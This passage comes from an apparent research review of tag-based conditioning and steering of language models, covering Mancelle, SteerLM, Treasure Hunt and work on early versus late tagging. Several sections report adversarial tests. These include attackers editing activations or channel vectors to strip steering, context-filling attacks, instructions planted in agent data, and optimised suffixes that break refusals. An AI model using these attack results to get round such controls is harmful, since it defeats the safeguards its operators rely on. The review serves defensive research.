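With that access, the protection largely disappears. Besides its normal input, Mancelle-3B looks up an extra vector for each token in 14 of its layers. When the researchers let the attacker choose those vectors freely, only 28% of the concept score remained. An attacker can't do this by typing text, since every real token has fixed vectors. When the researchers limited the attacker to blends of real tokens and replaced each blend with the nearest real token, almost all the steering remained.

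The team also subtracted the concept's direction from the model's activations. To exclude attacks that merely broke the text, they looked at settings that kept at least 80% of the original fluency. At those settings, an attacker could remove up to 39% of the concept from Mancelle-3B steered by examples. The maximum was 35% to 43% for LoRA on the three open models and 10% to 16% for prompts. Stronger subtraction removed most of the concept with every method, but also nearly all the fluency.

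Madsen and colleagues use this kind of access to steer the model. Their model learns a direction for each concept during training, and an operator adds that direction to the activations to bring the concept out or subtracts it to suppress the concept. To steer several concepts at once, they add the directions and rescale the sum. The directions are part of the model's own calculations, so operators don't have to estimate them after training, as they would with ordinary activation steering. The same strength affects the output more for some concepts than for others, so the method automatically adjusts the strength for each concept from one global setting.

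As with tags for bad text, both designs protect the controls only while the company keeps the weights private. Anyone with the weights can change the activations in either model, and in Mancelle's case can simply supply different tags.

### Steering away from a concept

AxBench measures how well a method introduces a concept, but safety uses often require keeping one out. Castillo and colleagues built a second test from requests that normally bring up a concept, and measured how far each method could suppress it. Mancelle worked best when they reversed the target, so that units marked present became absent and vice versa. This removed more of the concept than the baselines did for a given loss of fluency, and needed no new examples.

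When the researchers tried to exclude a concept by giving the program a negative description of it, the model wrote more about it. The program matches descriptions by similarity, and a sentence about avoiding mortgages closely resembles one about mortgages. A user who wants to keep a subject out should therefore describe the subject and reverse the result. The adversaries always tried to remove a concept that the tags were meant to include, so nobody has tested whether they could bring back one that the tags were meant to exclude.

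### How much the separate channel contributes

Mancelle differs from the ordinary models in that its developers pretrained it with tags, made those tags unusually detailed, spliced its documents and built the separate channel. The controls at 400 million parameters show that the combination works. Mancelle-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 with a fluency of 0.85, while the best fluent method on either control, LoRA, reached 0.93. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle-400M steered by examples still scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and no method on either control scored above 0.93. The controls kept about the same share of their starting scores, but those scores were lower.

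The controls were also at a disadvantage. The team fine-tuned them on the same conversations as Mancelle-400M, including the themed replies, but only Mancelle received tags that accounted for the themes. The controls' input gave no reason for an answer about food to sound like ecology.

None of the control models was pretrained with tags in the text stream. The two small controls had no tags, and the fine-tuned versions of Pythia were given tags only after pretraining. The experiments therefore don't isolate what the separate channel adds. A direct test would train an ordinary decoder on the same spliced text, with the same tags placed before each chunk as control tokens. At about 23 tags for every 256 tokens of text, the tags would take up roughly 8% of the sequence, so this looks practical.

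Castillo and colleagues tested splicing separately in earlier runs at the smaller size. Splicing raised the concept score at full strength by 12.2% without reducing fluency. It made little difference to how well steering withstood the first adversary, though they suspect that all the models followed instructions too poorly for the test to be informative. So splicing seems to help, but the model also learned to use its tags from documents in their normal order.

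The nearest evidence about a separate route comes from work on system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) rather than tags. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, added cross-attention layers to finished assistants so that every position could attend to the system prompt through them. Li froze the original network and trained only the new layers. A control had the same number of new parameters in the same part of the network but no special route to the system prompt.

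| Test, on a model with 8 billion parameters | Original model | Control | With the extra route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the system prompt over several turns | 60.8% | 42.3% | 58.6% |
| Success of attacks that fill the context with bad examples | 10.0% | 38.1% | 25.0% |
| Success of instructions planted in an agent's data | 82.0% | 71.6% | 81.9% |

The version with the extra route beat the control on the first two tests and did worse on the third. The original model beat both versions on the first two tests, so the new training had evidently done some damage, which the extra route limited. Li trained each version only once and also left the system prompt in the text stream, where user text could still compete with it.

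Li's results don't show how much Mancelle's channel adds, because Li's frozen network had learned to work without the extra route. Mancelle's decoder trained with its channel from the beginning, on text that it could predict well only by reading the tags. A model trained the same way but with its tags in the text stream might keep following them despite added text nearly as well, or it might stop doing so once the context grew long.

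## Whether tagging has to happen during pretraining

Labelling a pretraining corpus can take more compute than training a small model on it, as it did for Springer and colleagues. Post-training uses far less text. Their 939,000 fine-tuning conversations, cut off at 512 tokens each, contain at most about 480 million tokens, roughly 1% of what their largest model trained on before fine-tuning. If a model can learn to follow tags during post-training, a developer can skip labelling the pretraining corpus and can add new tags to an existing model without pretraining it again.

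Late tagging saves the most compute when the tags are detailed and come from a large annotator. In the published version of their paper, Korbak and colleagues argue that scoring text takes little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be much smaller than the language model. Their toxicity classifier and language model both had 124 million parameters, so scoring should have added about a third to the training compute. For a language model a hundred times larger, the same classifier would add about 0.3%.

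### SteerLM's attribute labels

SteerLM (2023) adds tags only at the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. People first rate a set of replies for attributes such as helpfulness and humour. A second model learns to predict those ratings and labels more conversations. The main model then goes through supervised fine-tuning with the ratings in its input, and users can later request the ratings they want. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with ratings from 0 to 4. Fine-tuning took 800 steps of 128 examples, close to two passes over a dataset of only about 50,000 labelled examples.

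SFT on labelled replies doesn't check whether the model's own replies have the requested attributes, as *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, has the model write several replies to each prompt and trains it towards a target based on the rating model. Bayes' rule gives the form of the target:

P(reply | attributes, prompt) ∝ P(attributes | prompt, reply) × P(reply | prompt).

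A reply gets more weight if the rating model assigns a high probability to the requested attributes given that reply. Post-training has an advantage here because in ordinary pretraining the model being trained doesn't generate text that a program could check against the tag.

Late training on attributes can also damage a model. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM, and the resulting model moved far from the assistant it started from and had a very high perplexity. The training procedure differed from the original, so this is only weak evidence against SteerLM. Castillo and colleagues based one of their baselines on SteerLM. That baseline was the fine-tuned Pythia that received a list of units, and it lost more of the concept under attack than Mancelle did.

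### Tags that the model can fill in for itself

In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) used a much larger set of tags, which they call markers. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on 2.7 million examples in 23 languages. The 90 tags fall into 13 categories, including quality, length, style, task, domain and language. Some came from information already in the datasets, and a language model supplied many of the others.

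Each example can contain its tags twice, once after the prompt, where a user could put them, and once before the reply, where the model learns to write them. The loss covers the second copy and the reply:

loss = −log p(tags, reply | prompt, some of the tags).

The training program removes every tag from the prompt in half of the examples, and removes half of the individual tags in the others. This teaches the model to follow the tags it receives and to fill in the missing ones. When D'souza and colleagues instead left some tags in every training prompt and tested the model on prompts without tags, it wrote the right language tag 1.2% of the time and the right domain tag 3.3% of the time. When they removed every tag from half of the training prompts, it wrote the right language tag 99.2% of the time and the right domain tag 74.9% of the time.

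Springer and colleagues mask the tags during fine-tuning. D'souza and colleagues train on them, so their model also learns which tags are common in the fine-tuning data. This does little harm when the prompt determines the right tag, as a French question usually determines the language of the answer, but it would defeat the purpose of Springer and colleagues' mask.

The baseline trained on the same examples without tags. On a set of difficult open-ended requests, GPT-4o preferred the baseline's replies to those of Gemma2-9B, an open Google model, 32.1% of the time. It preferred the tagged model's replies to Gemma2-9B's 37.8% of the time, a gain of 5.7 points. The gain was 9.1 points in domains that each made up less than 5% of the training data. The tagged model chose its own tags in this test, so the gain doesn't measure steering. Naming the domain and task first may work like a short plan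 for the answer, but the comparison doesn't show why it helps.

A test with length limits measures control more directly. The win rates below come from comparisons with a set of reference answers.

| Model and prompt | Replies over the limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, written limit | 36.6% | 14.4% |
| Tagged model, written limit | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Tagged model, length tag instead of written limit | 1.3% | 21.2% |
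| Tagged model, written limit plus tags from another language model | 0.8% | 21.9% |

The length tag almost eliminated violations, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The fine-tuning data contained no written length limits, so the baseline had no practice in obeying them, though a developer could have added some in ordinary words. The tag also seems to include a safety margin. In the printed example, a limit of 199 words becomes a tag of 199 tokens. English text usually has more tokens than words, so a reply of exactly the tagged length would stay under the limit.

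Other tags had smaller effects. Changing the quality tags raised the tagged model's win rate against the baseline from 48.2% to 56.5%, as judged by the reward model that scored the training data. When a prompt asked for an answer in another language, the share of replies entirely in that language rose from 69% to 79% on average, although it fell for Turkish.

Tagging in post-training can therefore give useful control over length and form. But D'souza and colleagues didn't compare it with tagging in pretraining, and the tags in their tests generally agreed with the prompts.

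### Switching to tags partway through pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging throughout pretraining with tagging that started later. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used tagged text for the rest, with the same documents in the same order as for the model tagged throughout. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each late start, and restarted the learning-rate schedule, as developers usually do for fine-tuning. They also tried late starts with their four other ways of using the scores. No late start matched tagging throughout on toxicity, personal data or code style.

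The paper gives exact scores for personal data, measured as detected items per character.

| Part of training with tags | Tagged tokens | Score | About one item every |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
| Last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| Last tenth | About 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last score, but that is the size of the whole training set. The figure captions give 330 million, and the error is still in the published version. The text also describes tagging throughout as two to three times more effective than tagging only the last tenth. On these scores, tagging only the last tenth led to 1.8 times as much personal data in the output as tagging throughout, and starting halfway led to 1.4 times as much.

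Models tagged throughout training also held up better against hostile prompts than models tagged only in the last tenth of training on all three goals, and usually better than models tagged only in the last half. On personal data, the model tagged throughout took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a late-tagged model reached after one.

Korbak and colleagues describe late tagging as learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. They also conclude that the result depends closely on how much feedback a model receives, which is a different explanation. The model tagged only for the last tenth of training had a tenth as many tagged examples as one tagged throughout. If 5% of its tagged text carried the good token, it trained on about 17 million tokens of good examples. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tags' timing from the effect of their number. Tagging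 only the first tenth, or repeating the tagged text at the end, would help separate the two.

### Tags introduced only in fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues found a larger gap, but their two models differed in more than the timing of tagging. One was trained with the warning tag in both pretraining and assistant training, and the other only in assistant training. After both were fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first and 30% against the second.

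The 8% also matches the result for the complete pipeline, which includes the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. If "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the two models need different baselines. Without the tag, attack success was 38.8% with raw text and 20.0% with all the new data. Late tagging would account for a drop of about 9 points and tagging at both stages for about 12. Tagging at both stages would still have removed a larger share of the successful attacks, nearly three fifths compared with less than a quarter, but most of the 22-point gap between the two models would come from the other data.

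Springer and colleagues applied their tagged fine-tuning to a model pretrained without tags. Its stories scored 7.06 for variety, compared with 6.64 after ordinary SFT and 7.67 with the full method. Tagging only during fine-tuning therefore gave about 40% of the full method's gain over ordinary SFT. The paper describes this result as holding across model sizes but reports it only at 1 billion parameters.

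The researchers also left the tags in the loss for this run, because a model that has never trained on tags can't learn to write them while they are masked. The model then learned its choice of subjects from the fine-tuning data, which the mask is meant to prevent. The 0.61 shortfall could come from the lack of tagged pretraining, the lack of a mask, or both. Fine-tuning the model pretrained with tags without the mask would show how much the mask contributes.

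Other work shows that masking can matter even when a tag first appears late. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, trained Llama 2 further on 18 medical textbooks. They put "Following is an excerpt from a medical textbook" before each document and masked that sentence. For a text x with a topic c that is obvious from the text,

log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c).

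Ordinary fine-tuning can raise both terms, so the model learns medicine but also becomes more likely to write about it everywhere. If a masked sentence states the topic, fine-tuning trains only the first term.

To measure the side effect, Zhang and colleagues checked which topics the model predicted after the words "The text is about". Ordinary fine-tuning shifted these probabilities strongly towards medicine. Fine-tuning with the masked sentence barely changed them, and it raised the loss on general web text only slightly. A random string worked about as well as the sentence, because the model learned to associate the string with medicine.

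A masked tag added late in training can thus protect what a model does when the tag is absent, but Springer and colleagues also need the model to write a wide variety of tags itself. One compromise would be to tag a broad sample of pretraining text, train the base model on it, and then mask the tags during SFT. Their annotator could label a billion tokens in a little over an hour on their machine. They didn't try this compromise, but Lee and colleagues got better safety results when they marked text in continued pretraining than when they used the token only in fine-tuning.

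### Starting the safety data at different times

Sam and colleagues studied when to introduce Maini and colleagues' safety data. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text until then. One series of models was trained with the warning tag as well as the rewritten text and refusals, and the other without the tag.

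The best starting time depended on how the model generated text and on the type of attack. With SafeBeam, which uses the tag to reject risky candidates, starting at the beginning of pretraining gave the lowest attack success on ordinary harmful requests. This held before assistant training, after it, and after further fine-tuning on mathematics. But when the attacker added a suffix optimised to break the model's refusals, SafeBeam worked better with a start 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag, the safest models were usually those that started at 20% or 60%.

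Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because the model has longer to learn which text the tag goes with. But an earlier start also means more tagged text. They note that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount of data alone can't explain all their results. The amount could still explain SafeBeam's advantage on ordinary requests, where the best model was also the one with the most tagged text.

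The study also provides little evidence about adding tags after pretraining. Even starting 60% of the way through pretraining left 240 billion tokens of training, about 500 times as much text as Springer and colleagues' whole fine-tuning set.

### Larger models and heavier post-training

The models in these comparisons of early and late tagging had 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Apart from Sam and colleagues' models, the late-tagged ones were trained on little tagged text, and they learned the tags through supervised training. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes text and training makes the highly scored text more likely, but left it out because the results were not competitive. Developers now use reinforcement learning far more heavily in post-training.

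It is unclear whether late tagging would do better or worse at today's scale. Korbak and colleagues point out that even the last tenth of their training was a large share by the standards of the time, when fine-tuning often took between 0.1% and 1.6% of the training budget. Castillo and colleagues say alignment takes up the final 1% of training. But 1% of StepFun's 17.6 trillion pretraining tokens would be 176 billion, over 500 times as many as in Korbak and colleagues' last tenth. Compared with training at that scale, their experiment favored late tagging if the share of training matters most, but put it at a large disadvantage if the number of tagged examples does.

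Larger models may also be harder to change late in training. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that models forget their training data less readily as they grow, so behaviour learned from untagged text could persist more. But reinforcement learning could reward a model for following a tag that conflicts with the prompt, and penalise it for following the prompt instead. Ordinary pretraining text contains few such conflicts, so Castillo and colleagues had to create them by splicing documents. I therefore expect heavier post-training to narrow the gap in steering, though it might not give the same resistance to attack.

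Heavier post-training could also weaken tags learned early. Springer and colleagues' models kept their variety through one pass of SFT with the tags masked. In reinforcement learning, the model writes both the tags and the reply, so rewarding a good reply also makes the tags before it more likely. Unless the developer excludes the tags from those updates, the model could settle on the few subjects that earn the highest scores. None of these studies applied reinforcement learning to a model that had learned its tags early.
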